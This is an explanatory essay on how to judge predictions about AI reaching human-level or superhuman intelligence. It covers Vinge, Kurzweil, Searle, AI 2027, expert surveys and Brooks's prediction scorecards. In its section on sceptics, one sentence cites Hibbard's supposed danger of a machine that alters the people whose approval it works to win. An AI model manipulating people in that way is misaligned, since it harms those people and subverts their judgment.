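# Wishful thinking in essays about thinking machines, and how to judge their predictions

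## What essays about thinking machines predict

A futurological essay presents general readers with an argument for a picture of the future. Since about 1950, mathematicians, engineers, novelists and company researchers have written such essays about machine intelligence. Most predict that machines that do particular tasks well will lead to machines with human-level general intelligence, and that those will lead, perhaps quickly, to machines far beyond that level. These essays are hard to judge because the machines they describe do not exist when the author writes, which leaves little to test, and because authors seldom list everything their conclusions depend on.

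Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, made one of the earliest dated predictions. Turing (1950) described an "imitation game" in which an interrogator questions a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. He believed that in about fifty years computers would play it well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. The mathematician I. J. Good made a much stronger prediction in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He thought it more likely than not that people would build a machine within the twentieth century that could outdo any person at every intellectual activity, and he argued that such a machine would design still better ones.

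*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), a book by the inventor and software engineer Ray Kurzweil, predicted that computers would overtake the human brain in memory and processing power by 2020, and that people would in time move their minds onto better hardware. The most discussed recent example, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a scenario about an invented company called OpenBrain. It predicted that superhuman AI would have a larger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

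These essays all make a threshold claim, a prediction that AI will cross from one level of ability to the next. The names of the levels cause confusion because two of them have had two meanings since 1980.

### Two meanings of "weak" and "strong"

Most writers now sort AI systems by how much they can do. Weak AI, or narrow AI, is good only at particular tasks, such as chess. Strong AI, which most people now call artificial general intelligence (AGI), is about as able as people at most intellectual tasks. A superintelligence is far better than the best people at nearly all of them. A lecturer at Simon Fraser University put it more simply to students in 2019, saying that strong AI can do everything a human can, while weak AI can do something at least as well as a human.

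Even when AGI is defined by capability, the standard varies. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) places it at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets a higher standard, the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and measures it with the kind of tests psychologists give people. On that scale, where 100 per cent means AGI, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and its successor GPT-5 scored 57. Surveys of experts have often used a third standard, machines able to do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) therefore treats AGI as a family of related concepts with no single threshold. Some definitions also include claims about more than capability. According to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), a superintelligence surpasses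 people in virtually all domains "and can potentially set its own goals". The second part is a claim about motivation, which a reader might want to see argued for separately.

The philosopher John Searle meant something quite different when he introduced the labels in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). He used "weak AI" for the view that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind, and "strong AI" for the view that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind and literally understands things. He had no objection to weak AI, but he argued against strong AI with a thought experiment called the Chinese room.

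Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with batches of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man matches the shapes as the rulebook directs and passes other characters back, eventually so well that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He still understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running the same program has nothing the man lacks, so running a program is never enough for understanding. The most common reply is that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook and paper, does understand. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, so that the entire system was inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. The dispute continues, because defenders of the reply can say that the man's ignorance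 doesn't show that the system he is running lacks understanding.

Searle grants at the outset that the answers coming out of the room are perfect. This matters for judging predictions because it means his argument doesn't limit what a machine can do. A system could have superintelligent capabilities and still have no mind in Searle's sense. Vinge missed this when he wrote that if Searle's critique is valid "we might never see a Singularity". A runaway in which machines design better machines needs good designs, and Searle never denied that a program could produce them.

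Kurzweil's book shifts between two meanings of "intelligence". Kurzweil argued that computing power per dollar doubles every couple of years, so machines will solve more and more problems that people cannot, and will therefore exceed people in intelligence. IBM's Deep Blue had already beaten the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. By the end of the book the machines are "spiritual", by which Kurzweil meant conscious. Searle reviewed the book in The New York Review of Books in April 1999 and, for the sake of argument, accepted every prediction in it about what computers would do. He objected to its use of the word "intelligence". A pocket calculator is more intelligent than any mathematician at arithmetic if the word means producing better results, but it has no intelligence at all if the word means having a mental life. Chess victories and faster chips are evidence about results, and Kurzweil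 drew a conclusion about mental life. According to Searle, Kurzweil covered the gap by predicting that machines would claim to be conscious and that people would come to believe them, which is a forecast about public opinion. Searle was a hostile reviewer, but even someone who thinks the Chinese room argument is wrong will find that Kurzweil never gets from better results to a mental life.

Sceptics can wrongly infer that a machine is harmless because it isn't conscious, as Searle arguably did in his review of *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of very capable machines. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, quotes him as writing that such computers have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency", and so pose no real danger of rising up and killing people. Hibbard replied that the danger lies in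 behaviour. A computer that flies an airliner can endanger the passengers whether or not it is conscious. Searle also made the narrower point that a machine without consciousness cannot be truly malicious, but Hibbard lists several dangers that do not require malice, such as a machine that alters the people whose approval it works to win.

### Wishful thinking, honest error and advocacy

Wishful thinking is believing something more strongly than the evidence allows because one wants it to be true. Wanting it to be true is not enough to make a belief wishful, since people can want something badly and still weigh the evidence fairly. A wishful belief can also turn out to be true by luck, so the outcome alone can't show whether a belief was wishful.

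Predictions about thinking machines can be wrong without wishful thinking. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed that ten people spend two months at Dartmouth College working out how to make machines use language, form concepts and improve themselves. They expected a significant advance on at least one of these problems in that time. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) considers how a well-informed reader of the time should have judged the proposal. It describes a careful plan by people who had already built working machines. Computers were doing mathematics that only very able humans had managed before, and nobody yet had reason to suspect that parsing an English sentence would be harder. There were still grounds for doubt, because Rochester's IBM 701, a leading computer of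 the day, had only 73,728 bits of memory. Anyone who expected human-like intelligence from such machines was assuming that most of what the brain does is waste. The paper nevertheless concludes that the proposal would have looked like the most reliable estimate available, though it turned out to be badly wrong. The organisers may also have been hopeful, but the evidence available in 1955 explains most of their confidence.

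Advocacy is a separate matter, because an advocate may argue for a course of action from a fair reading of the evidence, from a wishful one, or without believing the case at all. Good's paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", which is both a forecast and a reason to start building. By contrast, Kokotajlo and colleagues state that *AI 2027* "is not a recommendation or exhortation". This disclaimer states their aim, but it can't show that they kept their hopes and fears out of the estimates, and probably no statement by an author could.

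Wishful thinking is found among skeptics as well as enthusiasts. One of the objections to thinking machines that Turing considered was "Heads in the Sand", the view that the consequences would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that machines cannot think. He observed that people seldom put it so openly, but that it affects most of those who consider the question, because they like to believe that humans are superior to the rest of creation. He suspected that the feeling was strongest in intellectuals, who value the power of thinking more than others do. Turing offered no evidence for this beyond his own observation. He still answered the mathematical and philosophical objections on their merits rather than dismissing them as wishful.

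The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) begins with the remark that Searle "wants to reassure us". His conclusion about Bostrom's book is comforting, but he had held the main premise of his argument since 1980, when he was arguing about something else. The comfort is therefore weak evidence that wishful thinking led him to that premise.

### Types of prediction and the methods behind them

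Armstrong and colleagues count any falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction, and they divide predictions into four types:

- Timelines and outcomes, which put a date on a milestone. Their example is that an AI will pass the Turing test by 2000, a much blunter claim than the one Turing made.
- Scenarios, which have the form "if this happens, that will follow". If human-level AI arrives and people can duplicate and run it at little cost, mass unemployment will follow.
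- Plans, which claim that a particular method will work if somebody tries it. One such plan is to copy a person's brain from a detailed scan and run the copy as software.
- Issues and metastatements, which concern obstacles or the field as a whole. Nobody can build an AI without a fundamentally new understanding of epistemology, the theory of knowledge.

An essay can make several types of prediction, and each can fail independently of the others. Good claimed that an ultraintelligent machine would set off an "intelligence explosion", which is a scenario, and that people would probably build such a machine before 2001, which is a timeline. The timeline was wrong, but that does not make the scenario any more or less plausible.

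The same authors list six methods people use to make predictions. An author with a causal model reasons from known causes to their result, as physicists do. An author with a non-causal model extends a pattern without knowing what drives it. The standard example is Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power for a given price. An author taking the outside view predicts a case from the record of similar cases. The economist Robin Hanson, for example, grouped the rise of hunting, farming and industry as revolutions and used their timing to estimate when the next would come. The fourth method is philosophical argument, such as John Lucas's claim that Gödel's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, rules out thinking machines. The last two are expert judgement and non-expert judgement. Eminent people speaking outside their own field count as non-experts, including many chief executives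 and physicists.

Predictions often rest mainly on a different method from the one they present. Suppose an expert claims that AI will arrive when computers reach a certain power, and uses Moore's law to work out the date. The trend only predicts when the hardware will exist, so the reader still has to take the expert's word that hardware of that power will be enough. Kurzweil's "Law of Time and Chaos" similarly combines a trend, an outside view and a causal model, but rests mainly on his own expertise.

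It is hard to know how far to trust expert judgement about AI, because experts tend to do well at tasks that give them quick feedback, and people who predict human-level AI get almost none. Armstrong and colleagues compare the Dartmouth organisers with Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in AI, who in 1965 likened the field to alchemy and predicted that its early successes would give way to unexpected difficulties. By every reasonable standard the organisers should have been the better guides, but Dreyfus's prediction was more accurate.

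### An order of checks

In December 2026 the best AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have helped settle famous open problems in mathematics. No AI system yet matches the best human experts at nearly everything, and serious forecasters still disagree by more than a decade about when one will.

Predictions from both believers and skeptics deserve scrutiny. I. J. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably be built in the twentieth century, but none was. In early 2020, Current Affairs' *The Singularity Prophets* called the prospect of machines smarter than people across the board "an immense logical jump" and said computers were "nowhere near proficient" at writing articles for the magazine. It cited Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, among the researchers who thought the issue was of minimal concern.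 Five years later, Bengio recommended *AI 2027*, which forecasts superhuman AI.

The same checks apply to enthusiasts and sceptics, with questions about the author coming late because finding a motive does not refute an argument. Armstrong and colleagues advise judging a non-expert's prediction without knowing who made it or, if that isn't possible, imagining that the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber wrote it. If this changes how convincing the prediction seems, the reader had been judging it partly by its author.

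1. Fix what the author claims: which ability, compared with whom, by what date, and how probable.
2. Write out the assumptions the conclusion needs, including the ones the author never states.
3. Test the trend or scenario against evidence, and ask what would have to change for it to fail.
4. Look for what the author hopes for, fears or stands to gain, and whether any of it has moved the estimate.
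5. Score the forecaster on earlier predictions, as originally worded.

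## Turning a claimed threshold into something that can be checked

An essay that announces a threshold usually has one sentence that carries the claim, and it isn't always the one people quote. Copy it out exactly, together with anything elsewhere in the essay that dates it, qualifies it or defines its terms. Then write underneath:

- what has to happen, described so that someone could observe it
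- by what calendar date
- who decides whether it has happened
- what would count against the claim, and when

Those lines make up a resolution criterion, a rule fixed in advance that decides whether a prediction came true. "Computers will soon out-think us" has no such rule. "An AI will win the Booker Prize by the end of 2030" nearly has one, because the prize has judges and a date, but it doesn't specify how to score the prediction if the judges refuse to read entries by machines.

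Rewriting a claim can easily change it, usually in small ways, such as turning "could" into "will" or dropping "if nobody slows it down". Reporting that *AI 2027* predicts human-level AI in 2027 turns a single most likely year into a deadline. Readers can avoid such changes by keeping the author's words beside the rewrite and carrying over every "if" and "nearly". Where the wording allows two readings, they can write down both and judge each separately. If the essay offers nothing for one of the lines, it is better to leave that line blank, because filling it with a demanding definition of AGI makes the claim harder to meet than the author did, and a lax definition makes it easier.

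### Vinge's two datings

Vinge presented his essay at a symposium on 30 and 31 March 1993. Its abstract opens with "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence." Taken literally, this is a weak claim, because we could have the means without creating the intelligence. If somebody built a superhuman system in 2029 on computers from 2022, an admirer could say that the means had existed in time but nobody had known how to use them. The sentence to score is in the body of the essay, which doesn't allow this defence. There Vinge says he believes the creation of an intelligence greater than ours "will occur during the next thirty years".

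The prediction's deadline passed in March 2023, and the prediction was wrong. *A Definition of AGI* puts GPT-4, which OpenAI released that month, little more than a quarter of the way to AGI on its scale.

Vinge dates the event again in brackets directly after that sentence. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years, and a forecast of "thirty years" never comes due if people keep repeating it. Vinge therefore gave calendar years, writing "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." As of December 2026, the first half has held and the second has four years to run. The same paragraph therefore contains a missed forecast and an open one, so a critic and an admirer can each quote it accurately.

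The two time frames don't contradict each other, because a person can expect something by 2023 and still not be surprised if it takes until 2030. On that reading, the event is later than he expected but still within the range he allowed for. He offered the calendar years as the more specific version, so they are more likely to be his considered forecast, but he also left "thirty years" in the abstract, so a fair record should include both. He gave no probability for either. "Surprised" might mean one chance in five or one in fifty, and he doesn't specify which in the essay.

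The event Vinge predicted is harder to pin down than its date. He listed four routes to it: computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, large networks that wake up along with their users, links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human mind. Any one would do, so "AGI by 2030" is a harder target than the one he set. If "awake" means conscious, nobody knows how to judge it. The third route could be far too easy. He wrote that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test, so a lenient judge could conclude that the event had happened by 1993, twelve years before his earliest date. He also separated "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", which would differ from a human mind somewhat as ours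 differs from a dog's, but didn't say which one the dates were for.

As written, the claim is that people will create an intelligence greater than human between 2005 and 2030, by any of four routes. He doesn't say who would judge whether this has happened. The claim fails if no such intelligence has been created by the end of 2030. His statement that the human era will end "shortly after" is a separate claim. "Shortly" should not mean decades, since he talks elsewhere about what happens "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the event.

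Vinge also gave readers a definite sign of failure to look for, which is rare in essays of this kind. If the Singularity was not going to happen, he expected hardware performance to level off in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate the design work behind it.

### What "AGI" has to do, and by when

Recent forecasters mostly define their terms, but in different ways. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, regularly polls AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, and superforecasters, who have top records in forecasting tournaments. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the results of its eighth round, which ran in April and May 2026. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, mostly avoids the word AGI and forecasts narrower milestones. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo,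 Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave a date for one of these. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the dates for others much earlier, mainly because of an estimate that AI was already speeding up one company's research. The annual State of AI Report, by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends with predictions for the year ahead, and *AI predictions for 2027* (State of AI Report, 2026) lists nine.

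| Milestone | What has to happen | Date attached |
|---|---|---|
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | In every mainly non-physical occupation, a system on sale beats a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour | Experts' median is 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Automated Coder (Kokotajlo and colleagues) | An AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than give up AI for software engineering | Medians of mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) and mid-2030 (Lifland), as of April 2026 |
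| Superhuman AI Researcher (Lifland and colleagues) | A company would sooner rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Probably 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (Lifland and colleagues) | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65 per cent likely before 2028 |
| AGI (State of AI Report) | Not stated | 2027 |

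The LEAP definition is the most careful of these. The phrase about 2025 performance stops the standard from rising as professionals get better with AI's help, and the cost limit rules out a system that matches a lawyer for a thousand times the fee. The milestone counts as reached when more than half of the LEAP panelists agree that AGI exists. That makes the question answerable, but it means forecasters are predicting the panel's opinion of machines rather than what machines can do. A footnote to the same results describes the milestone differently, as beating the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a good deal harder than beating the 90th percentile.

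The median year of 2050 assumes that the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80 per cent chance. On that assumption, experts put a quarter of the probability before 2039 and three quarters before 2065. The overall chance is therefore about 40 per cent by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 60 per cent by 2065 (0.8 × 0.75), which puts the even-odds year somewhere in the late 2050s. This is rough, since medians taken across different people don't multiply exactly, but "experts expect AGI by 2050" overstates what the panel predicted.

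Two of the AI Futures milestones depend on whether a company would prefer AI working alone or people working alone. A mixed team might still beat both, so a headline saying that AI will make human researchers useless in 2027 would overstate the forecast. These milestones are hard to check because no company will actually have to choose between its staff and its AI. Outsiders will have to infer the preference, probably from what the company chooses to publish. The exemption for a "substantial deliberate slowdown" also needs a rule for what counts as one. *State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) recounts that OpenAI paused some of its frontier training work in 2026, and it is unclear how much longer or wider such a pause would have to be to void the forecast.

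Even one group's wording can change. In April Kokotajlo and colleagues described a Top-Expert-Dominating AI as "at least as good as" top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and treated this as what they meant by AGI. The November post says "better than", and elsewhere describes systems that can automate all white-collar work. AI could reach "virtually all" years before it reaches "all". The April dates for an Automated Coder, 2028 or 2030, are also hard to reconcile with the November forecast, because AI that can replace a company's researchers in 2027 could presumably replace its programmers by then too.

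The last forecast on the State of AI list reads, in full, "AGI 2027." The other forecasts near it are far more specific. One says that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a dispute rule assigning liability for purchases made by AI agents, and anyone can look up whether such a rule exists. State of AI Report (2026) says in its grading rules that every prediction should have a named event, a threshold and a deadline. A year later, the report's team grades each prediction as a hit, a partial or a miss. A partial is a prediction that was right in direction but failed a specific condition, and "AGI 2027" doesn't state any conditions. Its deadline is also unclear, because the forecasts are for the following twelve months, which end before 2027 does.

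Past grades show how much the exact words matter. The 2025 list predicted that a Chinese lab would overtake the American labs on "a major leaderboard". In July 2026 a Chinese model, Kimi K3, came first on a leaderboard for web development. The team recorded a hit but noted that the model led on one task, not overall. The wording allowed this because it required a lead on only one major leaderboard. "AGI 2027" is too vague for anyone to say what would count as a hit.

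Putting forecasts with different definitions on one chart hides those differences. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, tracks several forecasters under a single definition, which is that machines can do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people. It admits that for some of them this is "a bit of a stretch". The chart can still show whether forecasters are moving their dates earlier or later, but it doesn't reliably show how much they disagree.

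### Two wordings, seventy years apart

Wording alone can move a forecast by decades, even when the same researchers ask the questions in the same survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues. The researchers asked 1,714 of them when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked 774 about "full automation of labor", when machines could do the same for every occupation. In both definitions, they told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116.

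An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why, but offer several possible explanations. Respondents were told to assume that science continues without major disruption only in the question about tasks. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after respondents had tried to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing particular jobs may have made full automation seem further off. Respondents may also have thought of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or assumed, despite the instructions, that employers would have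 to adopt the machines.

A smaller change, to the format of the question, also affected the forecasts. Half of the respondents named the year by which a milestone would have a given probability of being reached, and the other half gave the probability of reaching it by a given year. For the same definition of high-level machine intelligence, the first group put the 50% date 17 years away and the second group put it 34 years away.

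*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* then changed the meaning of the figures by describing full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Some respondents may have understood it that way, but the question's wording excluded deployment. A reader who sees 2116 with that description will think the need for deployment obviously explains the gap.

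These opinions date from 2023, and AI has changed a great deal since. The same organisation ran the survey again in 2024, and in October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* described those results as "coming soon". The LEAP panel's median of 2050 can't confirm the older figure of 2047, because the two milestones differ. LEAP leaves out physical work, which makes its milestone easier, but requires a commercial product and the agreement of a panel, which makes it harder. The closeness of the two years therefore doesn't show whether experts' views have changed.

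### Crossing the line in pieces

Definitions matter this much partly because machines improve at different tasks at different rates. Suppose a job has ten equally important tasks, and machines master nine of them by 2027 and the last in 2060. A definition that requires every task puts the threshold in 2060, however early machines master the other nine, while one that requires 90 per cent of the tasks puts it in 2027.

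The researchers surveyed in 2023 also had trouble guessing the order in which machines would master different tasks. They expected AI to be able to wire a new home in about 17 years, prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals in 22, and solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems in 27. The last of those dates falls after 2047, when they gave even odds that machines could do every task. Different people answered the different questions, but the combined forecast is still inconsistent, because solving such a problem is one of those tasks. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium problem in September 2026, as Live Science reported that month, more than two decades before the forecast date. Robots have progressed much more slowly. In mid-2026, the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote that he knew of no solid demonstration of a robot doing even one of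 the basic jobs of physical care for the elderly, such as helping someone out of bed.

Paid office work is somewhere in between, and is changing fast. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent then scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for each of two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Whether AI "can do freelance work" now depends on the project and the model, so an essayist can find examples to support either a yes or a no.

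A threshold such as "answers questions people find easy" is also incomplete unless it includes how reliably a model must answer, because a model may pass on a single try and fail when it must be right every time. *Humanity's First Exam*, published by Kelly and colleagues at Google in November 2026, is a set of 544 questions that people find easy, built from questions that some model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. When the researchers required correct answers every time, across repeated tries and slightly altered versions of a question, the same five averaged 86 per cent. Visual perception errors made up 73 per cent of the wrong answers.

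Whether a system meets a threshold also depends on what counts as part of it. Benaich calls frontier abilities "spiky" and reports a coding study in which better tools, context and feedback raised the success rate of one model, GLM-5.1, from 52.5 to 65.5 per cent on 100 tasks, with no change to the model. A useful criterion therefore specifies whether the machine can use its tools, how many attempts it gets and how often it must succeed. Most essays leave all of this out, usually without meaning to be evasive, since there was no reason to think of it in 1993.

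### When the definition moves afterwards

Definitions can also shift between when a prediction is made and when it is judged. A company that builds something easier than it promised has a reason to keep the old name, while a forecaster who said it would take longer benefits from insisting on the old meaning. Brooks has worked in AI since 1976, and one of the companies he founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. On 1 January 2018 he published a table of dated predictions about robots, self-driving cars and spaceflight. He has reviewed them every January since without changing the original text, and has had to rule publicly on such shifts in definition.

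One prediction in the table was that no driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points would operate in a major American city before 2032, even in a restricted area. By January 2025, the Google-owned company Waymo was running a service in San Francisco that looked and felt like one. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) still lists the prediction as standing, under "hemming and hawing", a label Brooks invented for such cases.

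Brooks's reasons are better than the label. When he wrote the prediction, companies were promising cars that would go where they were told with no further human control. Waymo's cars can call on remote staff, who don't steer but do give instructions when a car is stuck. The companies don't publish how often this happens. Brooks thinks the service depends on this help, and his evidence includes the power failure across much of San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo's cars met thousands of dark traffic lights and sent so many requests for human confirmation that a backlog built up, and stationary cars blocked junctions. Remote staff also reduce the saving that made driverless taxis attractive, which was not having to pay a driver.

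The case against him is that the passenger is riding in a car that nobody is driving, and the prediction in his table doesn't mention remote help. He is relying on what people generally meant by "driverless" in 2018, which is legitimate evidence of his intention, but he didn't write it down as a condition. He has a stronger argument in the wording of the prediction, which specifies "arbitrary" pick-up and drop-off. Waymo chooses where to collect him and, he says, rarely leaves him right at his house. It is fairest to record both that he was wrong by about eight years on the everyday meaning of "driverless" and that he hasn't yet been wrong on the meaning the industry was promoting in 2018.

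He later relaxed the rule. He had also predicted that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028, and in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) he agreed to count services with remote operators, though not cars with a safety driver in the front. This was generous, since it made the prediction easier to refute, but it carried little risk. Waymo served five cities in 2025 and planned ten for 2026, so it would have needed to grow fivefold in 2027 to reach 50. If he applied the relaxed rule to the 2032 prediction, that prediction would hold only because of the word "arbitrary".

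Brooks interpreted another of his predictions more loosely, in his own favour. In 2018 he expected a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" to emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counts large language models as that thing, though in the same review he describes them as built on the networks behind deep learning, with many more layers. The ruling is defensible if "beyond" means "after", and he did say in 2018 that the key paper already existed, which was true of the 2017 paper on which these models rest. But a judge as strict about "beyond deep learning" as he was about "driverless" would have ruled against him. Readers can spot this difference because Brooks is unusually open about his reasoning.

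The form of a prediction also limits how it can fail. Most of Brooks's predictions have the form "no earlier than" a given year, so they are wrong only if the event happens sooner. They still count as correct if it happens fifty years late or never. For example, he predicted that electric cars would not make up 30 per cent of American car sales before 2027. The figure for 2025 was under 8.5 per cent, so Brooks calls the prediction solid but also "probably wildly optimistic".

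Such predictions still say something when they contradict what other people expect. In 2017 plenty of executives were promising self-driving cars within a few years. By Brooks's count, 18 of 20 such promises had come due by January 2026 and none had been kept. But a "no earlier than" date can't show that the forecaster knew when the event would happen. That also requires a "by" date, which is wrong if the event is late. Some of Brooks's "by" dates have been wrong. He expected tourist flights to the edge of space to be running more than once a week by 2026, and they are not. Vinge gave both kinds of date, 2005 and 2030, so his forecast can still fail. Brooks's dates for people on Mars, 2032 and 2036, have no upper limit. He now thinks they were far too optimistic, but he still expects to mark them "not wrong" when those years arrive.

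## Assumptions behind the step from narrow to general intelligence

Once a reader has identified what an essay predicts, the next step is to work out what the prediction depends on. Most essays give two or three reasons for their conclusion, but these are seldom enough to support it. The conclusion also depends on something the author has taken for granted, which is often the weakest part of the case because nobody has argued for it.

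### Writing the argument out

Write the conclusion at the bottom of a page and the author's reasons above it, one to a line. Then look for any idea in the conclusion that appears in none of the reasons. A very common argument runs: machines now do X, people need intelligence to do X, so general intelligence is near. Neither reason mentions generality or time, so the author must be assuming something about both. With the gaps filled in, the argument looks like this:

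1. Machines now do X. (stated)
2. People need intelligence to do X. (stated)
3. The word for X means the same thing when a machine does it. (not stated)
4. A machine that does X has much of the wider ability that a person who does X would have. (not stated)
5. What machines still can't do is not much harder for them than X was. (not stated)
6. More work of the kind that produced X will get them there. (not stated)
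7. That work will take years rather than generations. (not stated)
8. Therefore general intelligence is near.

A reader can test whether the argument needs a particular line by supposing that the line is false. For example, line 6 is false if a chess program wins by a method that is useless for anything but chess. Lines 1 and 2 would still be true, but the conclusion would no longer follow, so the argument needs line 6. When several assumptions would fill a gap, the fair choice is the mildest.

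Armstrong and colleagues call identifying an argument's unstated assumptions more an art than a science, and they found surprisingly little published advice on it. They allow readers to add assumptions that the author never consciously made, because the aim is to find the source of a disagreement rather than to win it. One example is John Lucas's argument that Gödel's theorem rules out thinking machines. The theorem is about formal systems. To apply it to computers, Lucas has to assume that a real program on a real machine is more like an idealised reasoner, which instantly proves everything it can prove, than like a person, who holds inconsistent beliefs and still functions. Whether this is true is a much narrower question than whether machines can think, and computer scientists know something about it.

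### Early success and the road ahead

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. A year later, encouraged by the chess program they were writing, Simon, Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw added that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would supply the extra problem-solving power. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), a RAND Corporation paper, reports that the program played legal but poor chess and in October 1960 lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice.

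Dreyfus found the same sequence of early success and sudden difficulty elsewhere in the field. In 1960 the creator of a program that proved school geometry theorems wrote that hardly an expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years later, but they weren't. Researchers on machine translation quickly built a mechanical dictionary, and many felt that a working translator was imminent. Five US government agencies spent about 16 million dollars on the work over ten years. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who reviewed the field in 1960, explained the disappointment by saying that researchers had solved many problems, but these were the simplest ones, and the few left were very hard. People naturally solve the easy problems first, so their early speed is a poor guide to how quickly they will solve the rest.

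The "first-step fallacy", a name Dreyfus later credited to Bar-Hillel, is the mistaken belief that any improvement in a program, however trivial, is progress along a continuous road that ends in AI. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, lists it first among four fallacies behind overconfident predictions. She also repeats a comparison by Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, who said it was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

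In the 1960s, Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman defended their optimism about human-level machine intelligence by writing that nobody had ever produced evidence of an insurmountable hurdle on the way to it. Dreyfus rewrote their passage as a fifteenth-century alchemist might have written it about the philosopher's stone, and every sentence still made sense. His version illustrates that the lack of a proof that a goal is impossible is no evidence that it is close.

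A reader can therefore ask what, apart from the early success itself, connects it to the goal. Sometimes there is a good answer. The "first steps" that Mitchell collected included IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, its question-answering system Watson, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which somebody had called a step toward general intelligence. The claim about GPT-3 has held up much better than the other two. Deep Blue only played chess. GPT-3 could already translate, summarise and do a little arithmetic, though OpenAI had trained it only to predict text, and its successors gained more abilities as OpenAI scaled up and refined the same approach. When a method works on tasks nobody built it for, that is real evidence that it could lead to general intelligence, though not of how far away that goal is.

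### Borrowed words

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the AI researcher Drew McDermott (1976) criticized his colleagues for giving parts of their programs names he called "wishful mnemonics". A programmer who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he needs to show, and may fool a lot of people, starting with himself. McDermott advised calling the loop "G0034" and then trying to convince somebody that G0034 does any part of understanding. According to Ireson-Paine's summary of the paper, McDermott admits to making the mistakes he ridicules.

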